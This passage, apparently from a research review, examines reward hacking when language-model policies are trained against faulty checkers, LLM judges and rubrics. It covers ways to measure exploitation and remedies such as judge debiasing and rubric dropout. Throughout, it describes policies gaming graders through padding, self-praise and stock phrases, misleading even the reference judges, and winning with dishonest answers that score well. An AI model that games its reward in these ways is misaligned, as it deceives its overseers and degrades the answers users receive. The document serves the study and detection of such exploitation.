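The LLM judge did no measurable harm. Its policy ended at 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for the exact reward. But this judge, a Claude Haiku model, only listed the features that an explanation cited, and a formula calculated the score from that list. It never had to decide whether an explanation was clear or complete. The result also comes from one run of 150 steps, which would have been too short for three of the six shortcuts in CHERRL to appear.

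### Can a test of the grader predict the harm?

The table is reasonable evidence that selection error can predict how much true quality is lost, although Arunkumar and colleagues measured the selection errors after these runs, so they weren't advance predictions. Every checker with a selection error below 0.1 left the policy's true quality at 0.80 or higher, and every checker above 0.19 left it below 0.72. The LLM judge scored the policy's first explanations at 0.884 when they deserved 0.731, so the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. The judge did no harm, which is more consistent with its selection error of 0.090 than with those inflated scores.

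This case also shows that the sign of the judge's error on test texts can be a misleading warning. The judge was slightly too harsh on those texts but too generous on the policy's own. A developer who wants to know the sign needs to measure it on answers like those the policy will write.

Arunkumar and colleagues argue that generous checkers are more dangerous than harsh ones, because a policy can seek out undeserved reward, while a harsh checker mostly wastes good answers. On their first set of runs, they estimate that generous checkers do 2.3 times as much damage for the same selection error. That figure depends on weighting the error by the share of training steps in which scores differed within a group, which they can measure only by running a policy. If we fit their figures without the weighting, generous checkers do slightly less damage than harsh ones for the same error.

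A second set of runs, done after both tests with different training software, supports the sign more clearly. The 15% misreading fault lowered true reward by only 0.01 to 0.02, while the two checkers that had led to padding lowered it by about 0.08 to 0.12 under the same settings. All three have a selection error of around 0.2, and they had done roughly equal damage in the first set of runs.

The size of the loss didn't replicate, however. With the sufficiency checker, the loss averaged 0.218 in the first set but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 across ten runs with the new software and various settings. The formula fitted to the first set predicted a loss of 0.311 in the first of those runs, but the actual loss was 0.084. For the checker that looks only at the decision, it predicted a loss of 0.389, but the actual loss was 0.033.

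Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether the size of the trainable adapter or the numerical precision could explain the difference, and neither did. In the seven new runs with the same model, Qwen3-4B, the exact reward produced an average of about 0.80 instead of 0.87, and the faulty one about 0.72 instead of 0.65. So about half the difference arises because there was less improvement to lose, which we can't infer from the quality of the checker.

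The arithmetic experiments are the strongest evidence that the loss of quality can't be predicted from the grader alone. Egashira and colleagues cut the near-miss interval in half, so that the checker accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided error pushes the policy steadily towards over- or underestimating.

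Arunkumar and colleagues present selection error as an answer to this problem, but it would have failed here too. The near-miss and keyword checkers accept every correct answer, so at worst they score a wrong answer the same as a right one. Their selection error on pairs of a right and a wrong answer is therefore exactly half the share of wrong answers they accept, and halving the interval lowers it. The "Certainly" and "python" checkers would also get identical results if a tester put each keyword into the same number of wrong answers, even though one led to a plateau and the other to a collapse.

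The difference comes from how the policy uses the word "python", and another policy may use it differently. When Egashira and colleagues started from a small instruction-tuned model, it never wrote the word, and the faulty checker did no harm. The same model collapsed under the near-miss fault at most settings, while the base models only plateaued.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach a similar view in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one comparison they report, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it, so accuracy on fixed answers was a rough guide to whether training would help. But they also describe ten training runs that used the same yes-or-no LLM judge and differed only in random seed. Five of them collapsed on maths problems, and testing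 the judge could not have predicted which ones, because it was the same in every run.

Testing the grader first is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and can reveal that the grader rewards padding. To estimate the harm, developers also need to sample the policy's answers and measure how often each suspect feature appears and how good the answers with that feature are.

### What these tasks leave untested for rubric grading

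With the keyword checkers, "Certainly" earns the full reward, so a policy that always writes it gains nothing more from a right answer. In CHERRL, the shortcut only adds 0.5 to the clean score, so once every answer in a group contains it, the bonus cancels and GRPO should again reward the better answers. Similarly, a rubric grader that gives undeserved credit on two criteria out of ten still leaves the policy a reason to improve on the other eight.

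The plateau in arithmetic therefore may not carry over to rubrics, and it doesn't explain why the biased CHERRL policies did worse on the task benchmarks. The shortcut itself may make the answers worse, or it may displace useful content. Researchers could check by comparing the final answers with and without the shortcut on each criterion.

Real biases are also less reliable than a keyword rule. When the checker accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, neither policy collapsed completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the fault. If a rubric grader accepts a false claim half the time, the harm could be much smaller than these experiments suggest. But a policy that can vary its wording might find a phrasing that works nearly every time, which it can't do with a fixed keyword.

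Faults can also interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" rule with the rule against English, so that English answers were rejected even if they contained "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and was only delayed. OLMo, which had only reached a plateau under the "Certainly" rule alone, collapsed completely. Rubric graders probably have many faults, so adding up the harm each causes alone could be badly misleading.

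The range of models is also narrow. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy with a faulty checker, 44 of which used a Qwen model, mostly on maths. A better test for rubric grading would use five or six real graders with different selection errors, measured on pairs where people agree which answer is better. Experimenters would train two unrelated models against each grader, with several seeds, and have people compare the models' answers from before and after training. If graders with higher selection errors consistently produced worse policies, developers could use selection error to choose between graders, even if it couldn't predict the size of the loss.

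## Measuring exploitation when the grader's biases are unknown

In CHERRL, the experimenters know how much of the reward comes from the bias because they added the bias themselves. Developers of an ordinary model don't know this amount.

Developers who suspect particular flaws in a grader can look for them before training. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy, about 5% of what a training run produces, to work out which of their 14 patterns the policy would exploit first. In four extra runs, a rule blocked one of the patterns, and they correctly predicted which pattern would come first in three of them. But this kind of audit can't find a pattern that isn't on the list. Mahmoud and colleagues avoid the need for a list by having stronger judges mark the same answers again and counting the points that only the training grader awards.

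### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using rubrics from the RubricHub collection. For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger grader, the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, each policy answered the same 300 test prompts, and its grader and a reference panel both marked the answers. The panel had three models from different developers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and its verdicts were not used in training. The grader and the panel received the same instructions, rubric and answers, so any difference in their scores comes from the models.

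A criterion is newly credited if the grader marks it as met now but didn't at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all the test prompts. An invented example with four criteria shows how it works:

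| Criterion | Weight | Grader at step 100 | Grader at step 125 | Panel members who accept it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| B | 5 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| C | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| D | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |

B, C and D are newly credited, with a total weight of 10. Of these, the whole panel rejects only C, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. If two rejections were enough, D would count too and the rate would be 50%. Criterion A doesn't count, even though the panel rejects it, because the grader had already credited it at step 100.

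*Rubric Dropout* uses a simpler measure with one stronger judge from another model family. Its overclaim fraction counts every criterion that the training grader credits and the stronger judge rejects, including old ones such as A. A lenient grader therefore has a high overclaim fraction before training starts, so only the change during training can indicate exploitation.

### Weak and strong graders

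| Subject | Grader | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rise during training in the share of credits that are wrong is better evidence of exploitation than the share itself, because a grader makes mistakes even when nobody exploits them. Judged against the panel's majority, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8% on the untrained model's answers to medical questions. The panel accepted about 29% of criteria for that model's answers to a set of medical prompts. GPT-4o-mini would then credit about 29 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 32.5%, and nearly a third of those credits would be wrong before any training. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives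 16% of credits wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the stronger grader reduces hacking but doesn't eliminate it. But in medicine, ordinary grading errors would produce roughly the same steady rate of 15–21%, so it could occur without any exploitation. In science, the same estimate gives about 43% for GPT-4o-mini and 17% for GPT-OSS-120B, both below the measured rates. Criteria that have just changed from "not met" to "met" may include more close calls than the rest.

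The rate can also rise because the policy has run out of easy ways to earn deserved credit. Suppose that between two checks early in training the policy gains 60 points of deserved credit and 40 of undeserved credit, and that between two later checks it gains 20 and 40. The rate rises from 40% to 67%, although the policy gains undeserved credit no faster than before. This can't be the whole explanation here, because Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of wrong credits also grew.

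The exploitation rate covers only the latest gains, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the reward is undeserved. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the reward calculated from the panel's unanimous verdicts rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. The policy kept most of its real improvement while the grader's own score continued to rise.

Results on HealthBench were similar with GPT-4.1, which isn't on the panel, as the grader. The score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 and showed no clear decline. Each setting had only one training run, so we don't know how much these results would vary between runs.

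### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for "met" and "not met" verdicts. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, within the range of agreement between human graders on similar tasks. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

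But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members, so we have little reason to assume the panel is right when the two disagree. The panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, no better than the panel's best member.

Judges that make the same mistakes add little to one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges and estimated that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same figure. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the number of effectively independent judges is

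$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

With the same correlation, a panel of three judges is equivalent to about 2.1 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found stronger dependence between judges on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its nine judges, from seven model families, were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges. With that much dependence, a panel of three would be equivalent to about 1.7.

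Choosing judges from different developers helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer, and also between models that are individually more accurate. A panel of the best available models may therefore share more blind spots than a panel of mediocre ones.

Shared errors can make the exploitation rate too low or too high. If a panel member makes the same mistake as the grader, the rejection isn't unanimous and the case drops out of the count. This could well happen here, because GPT-5.4 and both graders come from OpenAI. All three panel members may also be stricter than a human expert, which would make the rate too high. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors among rubric judges from different companies, and its LLM judges tended to mark work lower than human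 raters did. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because the panel must be unanimous, but this holds only if the panel's unanimous rejections are nearly always right.

A policy may also learn to mislead the reference judge. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which policies trained with reasoning judges wrote answers that also misled the stronger reference judge. These policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard. When the same tactic misleads both the grader and the whole panel, the measured exploitation rate can fall even as actual exploitation increases.

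### Three kinds of grading error

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the grader credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, they had GPT-5.4 explain in one sentence what the grader had failed to check, and then they grouped the explanations. The examples in this table are invented and concern advice on a sprained ankle.

| Kind of error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the answer contains |
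|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | Recommends both ice and elevation | Ice only |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Explains why to avoid heat at first | "Avoid heat", with no reason |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Advises an X-ray if the patient can't put weight on the foot | "See a doctor if it gets worse" |

The grader's most common mistake, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting an answer that had only one of two required elements. In another 21.1%, it accepted an answer that was merely on the right topic.

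GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the share of each kind of error was nearly the same for both graders and hardly changed during training. If the policy had learned one particular trick, we would expect the matching kind of error to take a growing share. The stable shares fit a simpler explanation, that the policy writes longer answers, which mention more of what a rubric might contain. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini and to 2.8 times with GPT-OSS-120B.

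These categories show which check the grader skipped, but not what in the answer caused it to skip the check. GPT-5.4 was asked only to identify the requirement that the grader had failed to enforce. If a confident tone had led the grader to credit a missing reason, the case would still appear as "treating something implied as stated". To find the cause, researchers could make paired edits to the wrongly credited answers, for example by removing the confident tone, and grade them again.

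Developers can catch some of these errors by asking the same judge for evidence. When Wang, Shi and colleagues regraded answers that contained self-praise, they required the judge to quote supporting text for each criterion. They withdrew the credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. This check should work well when the required content is absent, but it is less likely to help with imprecise matching, because the judge can quote a sentence that is nearly right.

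### When the rubric is at fault

A panel that scores answers with the same rubric can't detect a fault in that rubric, such as the lack of a criterion against rambling. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared each trained policy with the base model twice, once using judges with the rubric and once using judges without it.

In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. The same three models, judging without the rubric, preferred the base model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

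| Quality | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Inclusion criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalty criteria satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can satisfy those criteria by adding a standard sentence about seeing a doctor. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

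But the judges without the rubric weren't neutral. Their instructions asked them to rate conciseness and told them to score a long list with several mistakes lower than a short, accurate answer. This was in effect a second rubric, and it particularly penalized what this policy had learned to do. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors, not the share of claims that are wrong. An answer with one or two wrong claims gets about 5 and an answer with three or four gets about 3, whatever its length. When the policy satisfied more of the criteria that reward inclusion, its answers tended to contain more wrong claims, but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed. So the drop in factual correctness scores could be largely due to length.

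A reader may still be worse off with six wrong claims than with two, and few people want an answer nearly three times as long. The two kinds of judging do conflict, but we don't know how many people would prefer the base model's answers. Showing both answers to doctors and patients without the rating instructions would help us find out.

The gap was smaller on HealthBench, where criteria that penalise faults carry 22.5% of the weight. The overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points there. Mahmoud and colleagues see this as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the same policy was used, trained on the RubricHub rubrics, and the judges who gave the overall rating never saw the HealthBench rubrics. The smaller drop must therefore come from the prompts and the policy's answers to them, which grew by only about two thirds. Testing whether balanced rubrics prevent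 the problem would require training a policy on them.

A better grader reduced the loss in overall quality. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. These figures come from judging without a rubric, so a weak grader and an incomplete rubric seem to lower quality separately.

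### How often a generated rubric can be exploited

Some rubrics go further and reward a false answer directly. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. In one, the user demands a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The evidence includes no trials of prevention, so an honest answer must say that no figure is available. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials meant no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

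In this test, a model first writes a rubric from the question and the evidence. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest one. Claude Opus 5 then checks the answer written to score high against a list of what the evidence does and doesn't support. The rubric counts as exploited if that answer is dishonest and scores at least as high as the honest one.

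Rubrics from eleven models were exploitable on 8% to 26% of 150 questions. On 45 especially hard questions the range was 36% to 98%, but Qin and colleagues chose these questions because at least two of three earlier models had failed on them, so the second range is weak evidence about ordinary questions. Almost all the exploitable rubrics were for questions with too little evidence or conflicting sources. None of the three models with a published breakdown wrote an exploitable rubric for a question that merely contained a false premise.

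A plain instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the exploitation rate on the hard questions from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. The rate also fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol, though chance could explain these two changes. Rubrics built from the list of supported claims were never exploited in 45 attempts. The final check uses the same list, which makes this result less impressive, but it still suggests that a rubric can handle such questions if its writer has worked out what the evidence supports.

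Measured exploitation rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the checker. Opus 5 found 33% of the rubrics exploited, Gemini 3.8 Flash found 67%, and GPT-5.6-sol found 76%. All three had the same list of supported claims, and no person has settled which checker is right. Comparisons between rubric writers under one checker are therefore more useful than any single rate.

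Without an attacker, the rubrics did much better. A model that hadn't seen the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 hard questions, and the rubric was used to score them. For 13 questions, at least one of the five answers was honest, and the highest-scoring answer was honest every time. For the other five, none of the answers was honest. The test is small, and picking the best of five answers puts far less pressure on a rubric than hundreds of training steps do. Still, it suggests that the rates measured with the attacker overstate exploitation early in training, before the policy has learned to write answers that suit the rubric.

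### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running a panel of three frontier models at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, a signal that needs only the policy and the rubric. It measures how much the policy's normal behaviour differs from its behaviour when it can read the rubric.

At each check, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each question. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each of these answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it. If $\ell(y)$ is the average log-probability per token of an answer $y$, the gap is

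$$\Delta = \text{average of }\bigl[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(y) - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}(y)\bigr]$$

The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in its prompt. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −1.0 without it. The gap is then −0.4, so removing the rubric multiplies the probability of a typical token by $e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.67. If training teaches the policy to write such answers without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

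This works only if the answers written with the rubric are good, and by the panel's marking they were. In the medical run with the weak grader, they scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's normal answers never got above 0.38. (Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could read the rubric.)

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap peaked (came closest to zero) partway through training and then levelled off or widened. With GPT-OSS-120B, it kept closing until the end. The gap always peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the last check in every run.

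Answer length doesn't seem to explain this. Answers lengthened more with the weak grader than with the strong one, yet the gap stopped closing in the weak-grader runs.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried the signal as a stopping rule in medical runs with the weak grader and policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Stopping at the gap's peak would have left the panel's reward at most 0.13 percentage points below that of the best checkpoint. Stopping when the training reward peaked would have left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below. The signal was the better stopping rule, but both rules would have come close to the best checkpoint in these runs.

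The gap can't reveal a faulty rubric, because its target is answers that follow the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the base model. The gap also doesn't show which grading error the policy is exploiting.

The gap may not reveal a shortcut that the policy uses everywhere. If the policy ends every answer with "feel free to ask", the phrase is about equally probable with or without the rubric in the prompt, so it adds almost nothing to the gap. The gap would then change only if the shortcut also made the policy worse at following the rubric. Calculating the gap for saved checkpoints from CHERRL, where the onset of exploitation is known, would show how often it misses such shortcuts.

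### An agent that reads the training logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that looks for the shortcut on its own. It reads a copy of the training log that contains only the prompts, rubrics, policy's answers, step numbers and visible scores. The copy leaves out the clean reward and the bonus, so the agent has roughly the information a developer would have after an ordinary run.

The agent can open any step, calculate statistics and run its own Python code. It usually starts by comparing early answers with late ones and guessing at a shortcut. It then counts how often the shortcut appears at several steps and narrows the search to the steps where the count rises. Its report gives an onset and the evidence for it. For comparison, a simpler monitor used the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus, to read three answers and the policy's reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

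This table compares their estimates with the range of reference onsets that Wang, Hao and colleagues had calculated from the hidden rewards:

| Run | Reference interval | Agent | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench tone | 68–79 | 75 | No alert |
| HealthBench lexical | 91–95 | 86 | No alert |
| VerInstruct lexical | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct format | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench self-praise | 460–466 | 454 | No alert |
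| VerInstruct self-praise | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |

The agent didn't miss any runs. Four of its six estimates fall inside the interval, and the other two are 5 and 6 steps early. The format interval is so wide that an estimate can easily fall inside it. The monitor missed all three HealthBench runs, and giving it the visible scores didn't help. A single medical answer that ends with an offer to take more questions looks normal, and the shortcut becomes obvious only when nearly every answer ends that way.

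Wang, Hao and colleagues also gave the same log and language model to a general coding agent, which was free to search the log but was less accurate. It raised an alert in every run, but its estimates were 80 steps outside the intervals in total. In an early trial with a different model, their own agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct lexical run and put the onset at step 631, the end of the run, when the true onset was around step 116. The finished agent costs about five cents per run, so a developer could easily afford to use it several times.

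We don't know how often the agent would raise a false alarm, because the policy exploited the bias in all six test runs. The agent caught every case, but so would a detector that always reported hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues could test for false alarms with logs they already have, from the two runs in which the policy never found the bonus and the two that had no bonus. Answers also change during training when the policy isn't exploiting a bias, and the agent might well mistake those changes for hacking.

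The test also took place after training had finished. During a live run, the agent couldn't compare early answers with a late stage when the shortcut is everywhere, so it would probably notice the change later than the table suggests.

Its explanations were less reliable than its dates. It attributed the tone bias on HealthBench to padding with comments about the answer, and a version built on a different model attributed self-praise to a formatting template. A developer who acted on these explanations could correct the wrong fault.

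Each test run had one bias, which left visible marks in the text, such as a favoured phrase or a three-part structure. The grading errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found are harder to see in a log. If a criterion requires both ice and elevation, an answer that recommends ice but omits elevation contains no telltale phrase to count, so someone has to check it against the criterion to notice that it was wrongly given credit.

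## Testing remedies against the same measurements

A remedy can make a judge less sensitive to paired edits, make a policy exploit the judge less, or both, but one result doesn't guarantee the other. For example, a judge that has learned to ignore citations and a confident tone may still give extra points for triple spaces, which a policy could exploit instead. Of the four studies below, two test judges on fixed pairs of answers and two train policies on a modified reward.

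### Training the judge on attractive wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues developed a training method to go with JudgeBiasBench that aims to teach judges to ignore the benchmark's 12 biases. They take ranked pairs of answers, keep the better answer, and have GPT-4o write a new worse one that contains a subtle error and displays one of the biases. For the question "What's 2 plus 2 but spooky", for example, the new answer is "undoubtedly" 666. For biases that depend on order or surrounding cues, they edit the prompt instead. They then have GPT-4o check that the better answer is still better, and discard the 11.9% of new examples that fail.

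A generative judge first learns to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning from 100 examples per bias, then trains with GRPO. During GRPO, it writes four verdicts on each pair. Each verdict earns 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, minus 0.5 if the format is wrong.

Reward models return only a score, so they learn by contrast. If $s^+$ is the score of the better answer, $s^-$ the score of the original worse answer and $\tilde{s}_i$ the scores of the biased worse answers, training minimises

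$$-\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+e^{s^-/\tau}+\sum_i e^{\tilde{s}_i/\tau}}$$

with $\tau = 0.5$. Suppose the better answer scores 2 and the original worse one scores 1. The loss is 0.13, so there is little left to correct. Adding a biased answer that scores 2.5 raises the loss to 1.35, and most of the correction then goes into lowering that answer's score.

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after the benchmark's edits, and the percentage of initially correct verdicts that the edits overturned.

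| Judge and training | Correct before edit | Correct after edit | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, generative: untrained | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| Same, ordinary pairs only | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Same, with biased answers | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model: ordinary pairs only | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 |
| Same, with biased answers | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model: ordinary pairs only | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 |
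| Same, with biased answers | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on the biased answers. When Zhou and colleagues trained the Qwen reward model on them but kept an ordinary pairwise loss, the rate of overturned verdicts still fell from 33.3% to 14.4%.

But all three judges trained on biased answers became more accurate after the edits meant to mislead them. Going by its figures, the Llama reward model corrected about 60% of its initial mistakes once the worse answer had the biased feature. The judges may have learned to penalise the features. In training, a generated answer with a confident tone or an impressive citation was always the worse one, so treating these features as signs of error was a good strategy. The filtered benchmark may also contain edited pairs that are easier than the originals, but this explanation is less likely because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet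 lost accuracy on them.

If so, the training has partly reversed the bias instead of removing it. The rate of overturned verdicts doesn't show this because it doesn't count wrong verdicts that become correct. A policy trained with this judge might learn to hedge and avoid citations even when they are useful. Adding the feature to the better answer would test whether the bias has reversed.

Adding biased pairs to the training data moderately reduced the generative judge's general accuracy. It scored between 0.7 and 3.7 percentage points lower on four general benchmarks than after the same training on ordinary pairs, though it stayed above the untrained model on all of them. The standard mix had one biased pair for every four ordinary ones. Using equal numbers didn't reduce the bias further (11.9% of correct verdicts were overturned) and lowered accuracy on one benchmark, RMB, from 60.7% to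 53.2%.

The benchmark tests the same 12 biases that the judges trained on. Leaving one bias out of training and then testing it would show whether the judges learned to focus on quality or just to distrust specific features. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a policy with any of these judges, so their results don't show whether a policy would exploit them less.

### Prompts that raise agreement

Changing a prompt takes less work than training a judge. Soumik compared several strategies on the 400 ordinary pairs and the 200 deceptive pairs, in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. The swap strategy judges each pair in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ. The combined strategy does the same with a prompt that asks for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning. Each cell gives the percentage agreement with human labels, first on the ordinary pairs and then on the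 deceptive ones.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Swap | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

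The combined strategy produced the clearest gains on ordinary pairs, for Claude and Gemini Flash. Swapping made every judge worse on the deceptive pairs. Ties probably explain much of the difference between the two sets, because people had labelled 24% of the ordinary pairs as ties, while each deceptive pair has a clear winner. With the combined strategy, Llama's ties on the ordinary pairs rose from 14 to 80, which can raise agreement without reducing its bias. Claude's improvement must have another cause, since its ties fell from 98 to 50.

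Strategies that raised agreement didn't reliably make judges less sensitive to paired edits. The combined strategy raised Claude's bias score for markdown from 0.68 to 0.73. It also moved four of the five judges towards longer answers, with GPT-4o's length bias score rising from −0.04 to +0.28. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini Pro, but it didn't reduce any judge's preference for length.

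Swapping and the combined strategy each need two calls per pair. The combined strategy costs about $0.001 per pair with Gemini Flash and $0.015 with Claude. Step-by-step reasoning needs only one call, though a longer one. It is also more relevant to a rubric grader that scores answers one at a time, because such a grader has no order to swap. Soumik tested only pairwise judges and trained no policies, so the benefit for such a grader is uncertain.

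### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the judge unchanged but removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. All 16 answers to a prompt lose the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

The idea comes from neuron dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that it can't rely too much on any one part. A template that satisfies "well-organized" on every prompt now earns points only when that criterion counts, while an answer that is better on many criteria keeps most of its advantage.

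In the experiments, Qwen3 policies train on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which supplies no reward, scores the policies' answers to HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The table shows its average scores out of 100 over steps 400 to 600, with none, about 30% or about 50% of the criteria hidden.

| Policy size | Medicine: none / 30% / 50% | Science: none / 30% / 50% |
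|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

The science results for the largest policy are the most convincing. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini, the training grader, credited 89.5% of the criteria without dropout and 88.3% with dropout, which hid half of them during training. Claude confirmed only 46.0% without dropout but 53.4% with it, so more of the training grader's credit was deserved after dropout.

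The medical gains are less certain. Nearly every setting had only one run, but the 4-billion-parameter medical policy had two with 50% dropout. One scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. Run-to-run variation could therefore explain any of the medical gains.

Dropout also slowed the decline in quality but did not stop it. The largest science policy peaked at 67.5 without dropout and then lost 21.5 points by step 600. With 50% dropout, it peaked at 69.8 and lost 16.4. Stopping either run near its peak would have helped more than dropout did, but finding the peak requires a stronger judge or some other warning signal.

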